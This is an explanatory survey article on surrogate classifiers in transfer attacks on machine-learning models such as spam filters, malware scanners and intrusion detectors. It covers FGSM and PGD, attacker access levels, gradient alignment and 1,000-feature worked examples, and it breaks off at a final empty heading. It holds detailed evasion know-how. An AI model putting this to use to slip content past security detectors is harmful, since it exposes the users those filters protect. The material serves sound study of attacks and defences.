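# Surrogate classifiers in attacks on machine-learning models with many input features

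## What a surrogate classifier is and why an attacker trains one

A surrogate classifier is a model that an attacker trains as a stand-in for another model whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. That other model, called the victim, might be a spam filter, a malware scanner or a network intrusion detector. The attacker can use the surrogate to compute which changes to an input will turn a correct label into a wrong one. The attacker then makes the same changes to the input that goes to the victim, and the attack succeeds if the victim makes the same mistake. Researchers use the term "transfer" when an attack computed on the surrogate also works on the victim. Many papers call the surrogate the "substitute" and the victim the "target".

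An evasion attack alters the input to a trained classifier, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the classifier itself is faulty. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates the two by whether the attack happens during training or after deployment. Attackers can use surrogates for both. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) analysed both in one framework in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, but nearly all earlier work on transfer concerned evasion.

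### Features, loss and the input gradient

A classifier receives each object as a list of numbers, one per feature, and returns a label. Take a toy mail filter with three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1: the amount of sales vocabulary in a message, the amount of earlier correspondence with the sender, and the number of links. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the resulting score into a probability. With weights $w=(1.5,\,-2,\,0.5)$, constant $b=-0.4$ and a spam message $x=(0.6,\,0.2,\,0.8)$, the score is

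$$w\cdot x+b = 0.9-0.4+0.4-0.4 = 0.5$$

and the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns 0.5 into a spam probability of about 0.62. The message goes to the spam folder.

The loss measures how badly a prediction fits the true label. For logistic regression it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true label, here about 0.47. The input gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature, each of them the rate at which the loss rises as that feature rises. With $p$ for the predicted probability of spam and $y$ for the true label (1 for spam, 0 for legitimate mail), differentiation gives

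$$\nabla_x L = (p-y)\,w$$

which is the prediction error times the weight vector. For the toy message that comes to about $(-0.57,\,0.76,\,-0.19)$. Fewer sales words, more past correspondence and fewer links would all push the filter towards a mistake, and past correspondence has the steepest effect.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this list of slopes into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

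$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Every feature moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its slope. Here the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps the change to any single feature (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Other budgets cap the straight-line length of the whole change (the $\ell_2$ norm) or the number of features the attacker may change. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the toy message becomes $(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.6)$. Its score drops to $-0.3$ and its spam probability to 0.43, so it reaches the inbox.

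A change of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 is noticeable, but with more features, the change to each one can be smaller. In a linear model with $n$ features and weights of average size $m$, FGSM shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, so a thousand features with weights around 0.1 need to move by only 0.01 each to shift the score by 1. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this that having many input features is enough to make even a plain linear model vulnerable. Their logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent, which rose to 99 per cent after FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.25$ on pixel values between 0 and 1.

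For logistic regression FGSM finds the worst change within the budget exactly. For a curved model it is an approximation, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the point where the attacker computes it. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced the obvious remedy of many small steps, with clipping after each one to stay within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the iterated attack the form that later work mostly uses, projected gradient descent (PGD):

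$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any point that has left the permitted region back into it. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from up to 100,000 random points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient methods will rarely find a much higher loss. This result applies to the model whose gradient PGD uses, so an attacker who runs PGD on a surrogate finds something close to the surrogate's worst case, which may differ from the victim's.

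### How the gradient arises in each kind of model

A linear support vector machine (SVM) computes the same kind of score as logistic regression, $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$, but training picks the weights that leave the widest margin between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The gradient of the score is $w$ at every input. With two classes, it makes little difference whether an attacker raises the loss or changes the score directly, because the two gradients lie along the same line. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) changed the score directly in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, an early formulation of the surrogate attack that first appeared in 2013.

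A kernel SVM compares the input with stored training examples $x_i$ through a similarity function $k$, and adds up the similarities with weights $\alpha_i$ and labels $y_i$:

$$g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,k(x,x_i)+b,\qquad \nabla g(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,\nabla k(x,x_i)$$

For the common radial basis function kernel, $k(x,x_i)=e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$, each term of the gradient contains $-2\gamma\,k(x,x_i)\,(x-x_i)$. The gradient's direction therefore changes with $x$, and its magnitude shrinks almost to zero far from all the training data.

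In a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, the features feed a layer of hidden units, each of which takes a weighted sum and bends it through a nonlinear function. The outputs of those units feed the final score in the same way. Biggio and colleagues wrote out the chain rule for one hidden layer with logistic units $\delta_k$, input weights $v_{ki}$ and output weights $w_k$:

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}=g(1-g)\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k(1-\delta_k)\,v_{ki}$$

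Each hidden unit contributes the product of its incoming weight, its current responsiveness and its outgoing weight. In deeper networks, the product has more factors of the same kind, and standard software computes them automatically.

FGSM does not work directly on decision trees or ensembles of them, because their input gradient is either zero or undefined. A tree applies a series of threshold tests (such as "is feature 12 above 0.4?") and assigns a class at the end of the path. Random forests and boosted ensembles such as XGBoost combine the outputs of many trees. In each case, the output is flat between thresholds and jumps at a threshold.

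Papers differ somewhat on which models count as differentiable. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, list SVMs as non-differentiable, alongside trees. Their formula for the SVM ends in a sign function, which is piecewise constant, like a tree's output. Biggio and colleagues instead differentiate the SVM's score before the sign function is applied. An attacker who owns the surrogate needs only a score they can differentiate, and an SVM provides one.

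### From data to attack, at three levels of access

The attacker obtains data for the victim's task, trains a surrogate on it, uses FGSM, PGD or a similar method on the surrogate to find a change within the budget, and applies that change to the victim's input. Attacks differ most in how much the attacker can learn from the victim beforehand.

At the lowest level the attacker has similar data and no contact with the victim at all. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, give the example of a malware author who cannot query the detector that the malware will eventually meet. Demontis and colleagues worked at this level: in their digit experiments they trained the victim on 5,900 images and the surrogate on 5,900 different ones, with the true labels. So did *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic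 Classifiers* (2026), where the attacker knows which features the traffic classifier extracts and trains an XGBoost surrogate on public data. (A tree surrogate rules out a plain gradient attack, so the choice implies some other way of searching for changes. The study also repeated its tests with logistic-regression and small neural surrogates.)

At the next level of access, the victim returns labels, and the attacker can train the surrogate on these instead of the true labels. The surrogate then learns the victim's errors as well. Papernot and colleagues started with only 100 digit images, asked the victim to label them, and trained a first surrogate. They then created new queries by slightly changing each image in a direction to which the surrogate was sensitive, which doubled the set each round. NIST describes these surrogates as products of score-based queries, but Papernot and colleagues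 state explicitly that the victim returned only labels, not probabilities.

At the highest of the three levels, the victim returns probabilities. These carry more information per query, since 0.51 and 0.99 yield the same label but 0.51 is much closer to the threshold where the label changes. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural surrogate to reproduce the probabilities of three victims on network-traffic data: XGBoost, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. The last two are large pretrained models that classify new rows of a table using labelled example rows supplied alongside those rows. Many commercial services fall between the upper two levels because they return scores for only the few most likely labels.

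All of this is black-box in the usual sense that the attacker has no access to the victim's parameters, whereas a white-box attacker has full access. NIST defines the term more narrowly and would call an attacker who knows the feature representation and has identically distributed data "gray-box". Much of the surrogate literature makes the generous assumption that the attacker has this knowledge and data. Suya and colleagues found almost no work on what they consider the most realistic case, an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resemble the victim's.

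### Reasons to choose a simple surrogate

The clearest reason to train a surrogate is that tree-based models, such as random forests, have no gradient for an attacker to follow. The attacker can instead train a differentiable model on the same task and follow its gradient. Nassiri and colleagues used a surrogate in this way to attack an XGBoost model with PGD.

Simple models also need less data, and Suya and colleagues list shallow surrogates as an option for an attacker with too little data to train a good deep network. In the digit experiments of Papernot and colleagues, logistic-regression surrogates took much less computation to train than neural ones and stopped improving after four rounds of queries, about 1,600 in total. But with the better of the query schemes, a logistic-regression surrogate matched a neural victim's label on only 69 per cent of test images, compared with 89 per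 cent for a neural surrogate. When the victim was a linear SVM, the logistic-regression surrogate did nearly as well as the neural one, at 82 per cent compared with 84.

The last reason concerns the direction of the change, which is unstable when the surrogate is very flexible. The bumps in such a model's loss shift when it is retrained on a fresh sample of the same data, so an attack that climbs one of them may end at a point where the surrogate's loss is high but the victim is unaffected. Demontis and colleagues argue that simpler, more strongly regularised models have smoother losses that vary less from sample to sample, so their directions are more likely to work on other models. A picture in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows the simplest case, in which two logistic regressions trained on separate subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s end up with similar weights and so with similar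 adversarial examples. Simplicity can be compared only within one training algorithm (between a heavily and a lightly regularised network, say), because there is no common scale for comparing an SVM with a forest. Stability also has a drawback when the victim's boundary is strongly curved, because a linear surrogate gives the same direction, up to its sign, at every input.

### Accuracy, agreement, alignment and transfer

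Four quantities are easy to run together here. Accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs to which a model gives the true label. Agreement is the share on which surrogate and victim give the same label, right or wrong:

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat f(x_j)=f(x_j)\big]$$

where $\hat f$ is the surrogate, $f$ the victim, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Papers on model extraction, the copying of a model through its answers, call this "fidelity". *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) ties the two measures to different motives: a thief who wants a working product needs accuracy, while someone preparing a further attack needs fidelity. They can come apart a long way. Suppose a two-class victim errs on 10 inputs in 100. A surrogate that errs on 10 other inputs has the same accuracy and an agreement of only 80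 per cent.

Gradient alignment is the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and the victim's loss gradients at a given input. It is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. High agreement between the two models does not guarantee high alignment. Suppose two features always rise and fall together in ordinary data, and the victim uses only the first while the surrogate uses only the second. The models agree on every natural input, but their gradients are perpendicular, so a change computed on the surrogate does not affect the victim's score.

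A surrogate also seems able to help when its overall fidelity is not high. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies users who perturb their own images to correct a platform's mistakes, using a local proxy model as a guide. At the smallest pool size tested, 500, the proxy's overall fidelity was not high, but accuracy for the affected group still rose. The proposed explanation is that the proxy needs to recover the decision boundary only near the class in question. A closer test of this explanation used one randomly chosen misclassified image per dataset and failed on one dataset, so it illustrates the idea more than it establishes it.

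Transfer rate is the share of altered inputs that the victim misclassifies, but studies calculate it with different denominators. Papernot and colleagues divide by all the adversarial inputs they produced, while Nassiri and colleagues count only rows that the victim classified correctly before the attack. If the victim is 92 per cent accurate, an attack that left every input unchanged would score 8 per cent by the first method and zero by the second.

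Even a clean denominator can flatter an attack if the victim is fragile to any disturbance, which is why Nassiri and colleagues also tested random noise of the same size. On one of their two datasets, at the largest budget, the surrogate attack fooled XGBoost on 65 per cent of rows and noise on 26 per cent. On the other dataset the attack's lead over noise against TabICL shrank from 35 percentage points at the smallest budget to less than one at the largest. Agreement stood at 98 to 99 per cent throughout, so it could not have warned anyone which of these results to expect. (Their perturbations ignore the rules that real network traffic must obey, so the figures describe the models and not working attacks on a network.)

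An attacker wants a surrogate to show which permitted changes, and in which direction, will move the victim's score. How well it does this can be called its "informativeness", but this is not a standard measured quantity and no study reports it as such, so researchers use proxies. Gradient alignment is the most direct, though it requires access to the victim's gradient, which a researcher has in the laboratory and a real attacker does not. Demontis and colleagues also correlate the change computed on the surrogate with the change that a white-box attacker would have computed on the victim. Transfer rate is a poor proxy because defining an informative surrogate as one whose attacks transfer makes the claim that informative surrogates transfer better true by definition.

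## What the mathematics says a surrogate must get right

Of these proxies, gradient alignment has the firmest footing, because it appears in a short calculation of what a transferred change does to the victim. Demontis and colleagues start from a linear approximation of the victim's loss. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss at an input $x$, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. After a small change $\delta$, the victim's loss is

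$$\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\delta\cdot g$$

The attacker cannot see $g$, and so picks the $\delta$ that most raises the surrogate's loss. If the budget caps the straight-line length of the change at $\varepsilon$, the best choice is a step of that length along $\hat g$, or $\delta=\varepsilon\,\hat g/\lVert\hat g\rVert$. Putting this into the first formula gives the rise in the victim's loss:

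$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would step along $g$ itself and gain $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$, so the cosine is the fraction of the white-box effect that survives the transfer. Neither the surrogate's accuracy nor the length of its gradient enters the formula.

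A higher loss is not yet a wrong label. Demontis and colleagues use the loss $-y f(x)$, where $f$ is the victim's score and $y=\pm1$ the true class, so the label flips once the rise exceeds the score's initial lead $y f(x)$. For a linear victim the length needed is therefore

$$\varepsilon_{\text{needed}}=\frac{1}{\cos\theta}\cdot\frac{y f(x)}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

which is the input's distance from the victim's boundary divided by the cosine. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.5 doubles the change the attacker must make. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) has the counterpart for a whole population: an attack on a linear classifier subtracts an amount from each input's margin, and the errors it causes are the inputs whose margin lay between zero and that amount.

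### Sign-based and sparse changes

Under a cap on the change to any single feature, the attacker applies FGSM to the surrogate. The victim's loss then rises by

$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(\hat g_i)\,g_i$$

This is $\varepsilon$ times the difference between the victim's total absolute slope on the features where the two signs agree and its total on those where they differ. The surrogate can get every magnitude wrong without weakening the attack if its signs are right on the features where the victim's slope is steepest.

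If the sizes of all the changes may add up to at most $\varepsilon$ (an $\ell_1$ limit), the attacker changes only the feature with the steepest slope in the surrogate. The gain is $\varepsilon$ times the size of the victim's slope on that feature, and it is negative if the surrogate has the sign of that slope wrong. An attacker who may change $k$ features by a fixed amount likewise needs the surrogate to identify the $k$ features with the largest weights, and errors on the other features do no harm.

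The same surrogate can do well under one budget and badly under another. The gradient of the toy mail filter was proportional to $(-3,\,4,\,-1)$ for sales words, past correspondence and links. Suppose a surrogate's gradient is proportional to $(-2,\,3,\,6)$. It has the right signs for the first two features, but it gives links the wrong sign and far too much weight. With a cap on length, the transferred change has 34 per cent of the white-box effect, which is the cosine $12/(\sqrt{26}\cdot 7)$. With a cap per feature, it has 75 per cent, since $(3+4-1)/8=0.75$. With the $\ell_1$ cap, the attacker changes only the number of links, in the wrong direction, and the message looks *more* like spam.

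### Gradient size, alignment and loss variance

Demontis and colleagues turn the derivation into three measures. The first is the size of the victim's gradient,

$$S(x,y)=\lVert g\rVert_q$$

where the norm $q$ depends on the budget: ordinary length for a cap on length, the sum of absolute slopes for a cap per feature, and the largest absolute slope for the $\ell_1$ cap. $S$ is a property of the victim alone. It sets the ceiling for any attack, and the attacker's choice of surrogate cannot raise it. Stronger regularisation usually lowers it.

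Alignment is the cosine from the formula above:

$$R(x,y)=\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

It is the only one of the three that compares the two models, so it is the only one that can rank surrogates of different kinds, such as an SVM and a neural network.

The last measure concerns the surrogate alone. It is the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point when the attacker retrains on fresh samples $\mathcal D$ of the same data:

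$$V(x,y)=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell^{\,2}\big]-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat\ell\,\big]^2$$

Demontis and colleagues add $V$, which does not follow from the linear formula, to capture the instability of very flexible surrogates, so it matters most for nonlinear models and attacks that take many steps. They measured all three quantities on digits and Android malware, always averaging over many starting points. The same formulas cover poisoning if the victim's loss on clean validation data replaces its loss on the altered input.

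### A worked example with 1,000 features

Suppose that each of 1,000 features equals $0.1y$ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where the class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2020) studies data of this type, two Gaussian clouds with opposite means. The sign of a single feature matches the class only 54 per cent of the time. The victim model gives every feature a weight of 0.1 and has its threshold at zero. Its score averages $+10$ for one class and $-10$ for the other, with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{1000}\approx3.16$, so it classifies 99.9 per cent of inputs correctly. A white-box attacker who moves each feature by 0.1 against the class shifts the score by $0.1\times0.1\times1000=10$, which brings the average input of each class exactly to the boundary and leaves half of all inputs misclassified.

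Surrogate A has weights of equal size, but only 600 of its 1,000 signs match the victim's. Its average score is $0.1\times0.1\times(600-400)=2$ with the same spread of 3.16, and its accuracy is 73.6 per cent. Its cosine with the victim is $(600-400)/1000=0.2$. A change computed on A moves the victim's score toward the boundary through 600 features and away from it through 400, so the change must be 0.5 per feature to bring the average input to the boundary.

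Surrogate B has the victim's weights, but its threshold is $+10$ instead of zero. It correctly classifies nearly all of the negative class but only half of the positive class, for an accuracy of 75 per cent. Its weight vector still has a cosine of 1 with the victim's, so a change of 0.1 per feature is enough to make the victim misclassify the input.

If the victim uses only the first 500 features and a third surrogate uses only the other 500, each model's score averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2.24, and each is 98.7 per cent accurate. Because the noise in the two halves is independent, the models agree on $0.987^2+0.013^2$, or 97.5 per cent, of inputs. But their gradients are perpendicular, so no change computed on the surrogate affects the victim's score.

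| Surrogate | Accuracy | Agreement with victim | Cosine | Change per feature to bring the average input to the boundary | Victim's error after a change of 0.1 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim itself (white-box) | 99.9% | 100% | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| A: 60% of signs right | 73.6% | 74% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| B: threshold misplaced | 75% | 75% | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Other half of the features | 98.7% | 97.5% | 0 | none suffices | 1.3%, as before the attack |

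An attacker who chose a surrogate by accuracy or agreement would pick the one useless surrogate. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proposed the split-feature case as a thought experiment in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They expected a model trained on all the features to transfer to both halves. In this example it would, with a cosine of 0.71 to each.

B's threshold is harmless only if the attacker uses the whole budget. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate changes its label would leave the average positive input unchanged, because it already lies on B's boundary, and would move the average negative input twice as far as necessary. More generally, Demontis and colleagues advise against stopping at the surrogate's boundary because an input that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to fool another model.

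### When accuracy does track alignment

The example separates accuracy from alignment by design, and on the same data the two can also be closely tied. Let $\mu$ be the vector of class means (here 0.1 in every feature, with length 3.16). With equal independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and a threshold at zero, any linear surrogate with weights $\hat w$ has the accuracy

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma}\cos(\hat w,\mu)\right)$$

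where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first victim's weights point exactly along $\mu$, so the cosine in this formula is $R$. An $R$ of 0.2 goes with 73.6 per cent accuracy, 0.5 with 94.3 and 1 with 99.9. Accuracy and alignment rise together, and choosing the most accurate surrogate would be the right policy. The scale is very uneven, though: the last 5.6 points of accuracy double the alignment and halve the change needed.

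The same formula applies to the split-feature case, where the victim and the surrogate each lie 45 degrees from $\mu$, on opposite sides. Two models that are both 98.7 per cent accurate on these data can be anything from parallel to perpendicular, but if both are 99.8 per cent accurate, the cosine of the angle between them cannot fall below about 0.66.

On other data, accuracy and alignment are even less closely related. If the data include one more feature with the value $0.01y$ and noise of only 0.001, a surrogate that uses only that feature will be more accurate than the victim and perpendicular to it. Correlated features have a similar effect, because a model can shift weight from one to another with little loss of accuracy. Whether accuracy matters less than alignment therefore depends on the data and the training method, and algebra alone cannot settle it. *Unique properties of adversarially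 trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) gives another reason for caution with such examples. On simple Gaussian data, a classifier can reach perfect test accuracy even if an arbitrarily strong adversary perturbed its training data, but this does not happen with ordinary photographs.

### Why many features help the attacker

In the example, changing each feature by 0.1 in the right direction moves the victim's score by 10. If the signs of the changes are random, most contributions cancel and the typical shift is only $0.1\times0.1\times\sqrt{1000}\approx0.32$. The shift grows in proportion to the number of features when all the signs are correct, but only in proportion to the square root of that number when they are random. With many features, a surrogate that is barely better than chance on each one can therefore still be useful. With ten features, six correct signs and four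 wrong ones give a net gain of two, which is less than the chance fluctuation of about three. With 1,000 features, the same proportion gives a net gain of 200, against a fluctuation of about 32.

If the information is spread over more features, the attacker can also make each change smaller. The victim reaches 99.9 per cent accuracy when $\lVert\mu\rVert\approx3.16$. With ten equally informative features, each needs a mean of 1, which is as large as the noise, and an attacker must move every feature by that much. With 100,000 features, each needs a mean of 0.01, and a change of that size would be invisible against the noise. The whole change has length 3.16 in both cases, but the length of a typical input grows with the square root of the number of features.

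Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a version of this contrast for data spread over two overlapping balls of radius 1. If the centres are 0.1 apart in 10,000 dimensions and the data is uniform in each ball, then by their bounds a well-aimed change of length 0.1 can flip more than 99.999 per cent of inputs, while a random change of up to that length flips at most 0.003 per cent. They also proved that in high dimensions, a change that pushes one input clearly across the boundary will also push most others of its class across. On photographs, random changes ten times as long as a successful attack mostly failed to fool the networks they trained.

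Chance alignment is correspondingly rare. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, worked out the cosine between a fixed direction and a randomly rotated copy of it in $H$ dimensions. It averages zero, with a typical size of $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ and a tail that shrinks exponentially:

$$\Pr\{|R|\ge t\}\le 2\exp\!\big(-\tfrac12(H-1)t^2\big)$$

In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a size of 0.025, and a cosine of 0.2, positive or negative, would occur by chance less than once in 200 million draws. So surrogate A, despite its faults, must have learned something about the victim's task.

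Gupta and colleagues derived this to explain why attacks on inputs transfer differently from attacks on hidden layers. They compared two networks that compute exactly the same function through differently rotated hidden layers. A change to the input harms both equally, but a change to one network's hidden layer has the random cosine above when the attacker applies it to the other. A surrogate for input attacks therefore has to match how the victim responds to inputs, and the surrogate's internal representation doesn't matter.

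An attacker can also use partial knowledge to narrow a search. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) showed in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* that a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional input space captures about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the length of a linear victim's gradient. With 10,000 standard Gaussian features, a typical input has length 100, and some change of length 10 within a random 100-dimensional subspace flips about 68 per cent of the positive inputs. The attacker still has to find the right direction within the subspace, for example by querying the victim.

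### How uncertain weights set the strength of the attack

Both sides estimate their weights from finite data, and this limits alignment even if they use the same method. In the 1,000-feature example, suppose the victim and the surrogate each take as weights the average of $y\,x$ over $n$ labelled examples of their own. Each weight vector is then $\mu$ plus estimation noise, whose squared length is about $1000/n$, and the expected alignment is roughly

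$$R\approx\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2+1000/n}$$

When each model is trained on 1,000 examples, $R$ is 0.91. With 100 each, both models are 98.7 per cent accurate and $R$ is 0.5. With ten each, both are still 83 per cent accurate, but $R$ is only 0.09. Estimation noise hurts alignment more than accuracy here because alignment is affected by the noise in both models. In the formula, every extra feature also adds noise to the gradient, whether or not it carries information.

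An attacker can compensate by pushing harder, and Gubri (2018), in *Adversarial Perturbation Intensity Achieving Chosen Intra-Technique Transferability Level for Logistic Regression*, calculated how much harder. For large samples, the estimated weights of a logistic regression are approximately normal, with a covariance matrix $C$ that the attacker can compute from the surrogate's own data. The victim's score on an altered input is a weighted sum of those weights, so to the attacker it is a normal variable too. Start with the change $\delta_0$ that just takes a spam message $x$ to the surrogate's boundary, and multiply it by an intensity $\lambda$. To fool the victim with probability $\alpha$, the attacker solves

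$$(x+\lambda\delta_0)\cdot\hat\beta+z_\alpha\sqrt{(x+\lambda\delta_0)^{\!\top} C\,(x+\lambda\delta_0)}=0$$

where $\hat\beta$ holds the surrogate's weights, $z_\alpha$ is the normal quantile (1.645 for 95 per cent), and $x$ includes a constant 1 for the intercept. The equation becomes a quadratic in $\lambda$.

At $\lambda=1$ the altered message lies on the surrogate's boundary and has an even chance of fooling the victim. Suppose the message originally scored 2 and, for simplicity, that the victim's score has a constant standard deviation of 0.5. For a 95 per cent chance of fooling the victim, the expected score must fall to $-1.645\times0.5\approx-0.82$, so $\lambda$ must be about 1.41.

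Gubri applied the method to a public spam dataset, fitting the regression in three ways that were all close to 93 per cent accurate. For one arbitrary message and a 95 per cent success rate, the required intensities were 1.28, 1.33 and 12.06. Most of the difference came from a single weight, which one fitting routine estimated at $-48$ and another at $-3$. The surrogate's own confidence would have been a poor guide to the intensity needed, because at the two lower intensities it gave the altered message a 2 and a 1 per cent probability of being spam, when the calculated chance of detection was 5 per cent. Very strong regularisation reduced the variance of the weights and therefore the intensity required, so regularising the victim model to stabilise its predictions can also make them easier to anticipate.

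The calculation assumes that the attacker has plenty of data from the victim's distribution and knows its exact fitting method, including regularisation. It also ignores the surrogate's own sampling error by treating the surrogate's weights as the true centre of the distribution from which the victim's weights come. With samples of equal size, the relevant variance is closer to twice Gubri's figure, so the formula will tend to overestimate the attack's success. Gubri reports the intensities from his experiments but does not test them on separately trained victims.

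### Why separately trained models share directions

A model trained on one sample need not be vulnerable in the direction that another model's weights suggest. Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018), in *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, drew two linear classifiers that both separate the same data, placed so that a step straight across one boundary never crosses the other. They then proved that a shared direction exists all the same. It is the weight vector $w^*$ of the maximum-margin SVM, which is a weighted sum of training examples, $w^*=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i x_i$, with $\alpha_i\ge0$ and $\sum_i\alpha_i y_i=0$. For any other linear classifier $(w,b)$ that gets every training example right by a margin of at least $\gamma$,

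$$w\cdot w^*=\sum_i\alpha_i y_i\,(w\cdot x_i+b)\ \ge\ \gamma\sum_i\alpha_i>0$$

Every such classifier therefore has a positive cosine with $w^*$, and a long enough step against $w^*$ fools them all.

The theorem also has a version for two classifiers trained on independent samples of size $n$. With high probability, a single direction fools both on a large share of the training examples, though the guarantee is meaningful only when $n$ is well above $4B^2r^2$, where $B$ bounds the length of the weights and $r$ that of the inputs. Neither result limits the length of the step, and in the second, the shared direction is defined by a subset of examples that the attacker does not know. Charles and colleagues also found that their shared directions for certain two-layer networks carry over to linear classifiers, but directions for linear classifiers can fail on those networks. This seems to favour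 complex surrogates, whereas Demontis and colleagues argue for simple ones. But the theorem concerns directions that exist for a whole class of models, while an attacker has only the direction computed on one surrogate from a limited sample, where instability matters.

Tramèr and colleagues asked how many such directions there are. If a change must have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient to succeed, the largest set of mutually perpendicular directions that succeed has $1/\alpha^2$ members, rounded down (and never more than the number of features). With five times the white-box budget, an attacker needs a cosine of only 0.2, and so has 25 perpendicular directions to choose from. Tramèr and colleagues tested two fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with changes of length up to 5. They found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled the source network, of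 which 25 also fooled the target. A random change of length 5 in the space these directions span fooled the source 99 per cent of the time and the target 89 per cent. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions that fooled the source, of which only about two also fooled the target.

They also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. A source network's boundary was on average 1.64 from a test image in the adversarial direction, and the target's boundary was 0.32 closer or farther. Adversarial training of the target, meaning training on attacked examples, widened this gap only to 0.63, so a change of length 5 in that direction still crosses both boundaries.

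An attacker sometimes needs no surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each image of a 3 or a 7 along the difference between the two class averages, which anyone with labelled data can compute. A shift of length 4 cut the accuracy of a linear model from 98 to 39 per cent, of a fully connected network from 99 to 43, and of a convolutional network from nearly 100 to 76. On Android malware data with 1,000 yes-or-no features, the same method changed fewer than ten features on average and reduced a linear model to 65 per cent accuracy and a neural network to 72. Their theorem gives two conditions for the attack to work. The victim's final weights must point partly in the direction of the difference between the class averages, and its internal features must roughly preserve the direction of the shift. Every accurate linear or quadratic model for the digits met the first condition. The convolutional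 network failed the second, which fits its smaller drop in accuracy.

Linear and quadratic models that distinguish 3s from 7s normally share more than 60 per cent of their adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues also built a counterexample by adding two pixels to each image, with signs that matched in every 7 and differed in every 3. A linear model cannot use this pattern, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and classify perfectly. Both models remained easy to fool, but the kind of change that fooled one did not work on the other.

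A common explanation attributes all this to the data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that different models learn similar functions, so the direction of a change carries over between them. Ilyas and colleagues added in 2019 that many features are predictive but fragile. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) summarises their view that models trained for the same task can rely on similar fragile features, so a change to those features misleads them all. The worked example is an exaggerated version of that situation, with a thousand weak features that any good classifier would benefit from using. The split-feature case and the two added pixels show what happens when models use different features.

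A newer account concerns how neural networks store concepts. They can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by storing them in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition, so changing one concept interferes with others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that correlations in the data constrain how the concepts overlap, so models trained on similar data have similar weak points, which helps explain why attacks transfer between them. It found the predicted geometry in image classifiers, but describes superposition as sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Linear models, for example, are vulnerable even though they have no hidden layer in which superposition could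 occur. Like the older account, this one suggests that an attacker should train the surrogate on data that resembles the victim's.

### Where the linear approximation fails

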